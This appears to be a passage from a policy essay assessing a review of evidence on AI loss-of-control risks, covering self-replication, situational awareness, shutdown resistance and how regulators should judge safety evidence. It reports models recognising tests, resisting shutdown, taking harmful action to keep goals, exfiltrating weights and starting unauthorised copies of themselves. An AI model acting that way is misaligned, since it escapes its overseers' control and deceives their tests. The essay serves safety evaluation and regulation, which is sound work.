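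The evidence was old when the review came out. Uuk and colleagues searched for studies until August 2025 and assessed systems available up to the middle of that year. They describe those systems as one generation behind, but models had become much better at replication by Palisade's experiment in May 2026. If raters gave that experiment the same grades as Pan and colleagues' study, there would be two weak verdicts for replication and one against. That would probably be enough to rate replication "weakly plausible", since a margin of three to two decided the verdict on situational awareness.

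The verdict on situational awareness has held up least well. Uuk and colleagues found it the most sensitive to how strictly people scored. It also predates Mythos 5.2, which considered that it might be in a test in nearly all of the AI Security Institute's runs. Recognising a test is only one part of situational awareness, but it is the part that matters most for shutdown tests. A regulator who relied on the verdict of "weakly implausible" might trust a clean result on such a test too much.

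The choice of studies also limits what the review can establish about shutdown. Its evidence on self-preservation comes from Lynch and colleagues (2025) and Greenblatt and colleagues (2024). Both studies used artificial crises, and in the first, the model could keep its goal only by taking harmful action. The review does not grade Palisade's shutdown experiments or Google DeepMind's response to them, which dealt more directly with whether unclear instructions caused models to resist shutdown. It also leaves out passive loss of control through dependence on AI.

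Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results. They argue that this strengthens their cautious conclusion, because even a selection skewed towards alarming findings produced only weak verdicts. That argument holds for the studies they graded, but it doesn't cover dangers that researchers have not tested realistically.

The grading was fairly consistent, with all three raters agreeing on 60% of the 75 scores and at least two agreeing on all but one. However, 79% of their votes were "caution", so much of this agreement could have arisen by chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, one standard measure that corrects for chance gave 0.24, and another, designed for lopsided votes like these, gave 0.67. The raters had also seen AI-generated lists of each study's possible flaws, which may have pushed them towards the same answers.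 The bigger problem is that, with so many votes the same, the scores do little to separate strong studies from weak ones.

### When a realistic test would be irresponsible

Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to achieve high external validity in tests of the most dangerous properties. The most realistic test of replication would be to give a capable model its own weights and access to the open internet, then check whether people could get every copy back. If the model succeeded, the test could cause the loss of control it was meant to assess. The events of July 2026 support this concern, because tests at OpenAI and the AI Security Institute affected people outside those organisations even though neither was testing whether a model could escape permanently.

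This is a problem for the Code, which requires external validity, though it uses the term less strictly than the review does. Under the Code, developers can show external validity by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is. The review's top grade also requires a representative range of models, which a developer testing one model before release doesn't need. A test that Uuk and colleagues rated "caution" might therefore still satisfy the Code.

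Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to demand the same standard of evidence for every kind of risk, since loss of control is harder to study than dangers with simpler causes. I think regulators should apply this advice when deciding whether to take a danger seriously, but not when deciding whether a developer has shown that its model is safe. If they applied it to the second decision, a developer could argue that its weak evidence of safety is good enough because nobody could responsibly collect anything better.

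Clymer and colleagues argue that an unrealistic test can still be strong evidence if it is much easier than the real task. If testers drew out a model's full ability and it couldn't copy itself onto badly defended machines, even with plenty of attempts and nobody trying to stop it, a regulator could accept that result without a more realistic test. The developer would have to list each difference between the test and the real world and explain whether it helps or hinders the model. A small computing budget, for example, makes the test harder than a real attempt and weakens the argument.

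Some parts of a realistic test can be run safely on their own. A developer could build a copy of its security system with no outside connection and put a file of random numbers where the model's weights would be. If the model got the file out of protected storage, the developer would learn, without putting a working model at risk, that its defences had failed. Shutdown drills with dummy copies can measure how quickly people respond. None of these tests shows how a model would perform over a whole escape attempt, but they replace some of the guesswork with measurements.

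Once a model passes the easier test, the developer can no longer claim that the model can't replicate, and the lack of a realistic test should not count in the developer's favour. The regulator should then ask for evidence about what would stop the model: how well the developer protects the weights, how often monitoring catches a skilled red team, and how long it takes to stop every copy. If that evidence is also too weak, the developer should restrict or delay the release, as the Code already requires of developers who can't justify the risk as acceptable. Releasing the weights for anyone to download would need the strongest justification, because most of that evidence would not apply to other people's copies.

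Uuk and colleagues also recommend monitoring and incident reports after release, which can reveal early failures, such as an agent starting unauthorised copies of itself that staff then remove. But they warn that people might not detect the most severe incidents, trace them to a model or recover from them. Regulators therefore can't count on monitoring to correct the mistake if they let a developer release a model on weak evidence.
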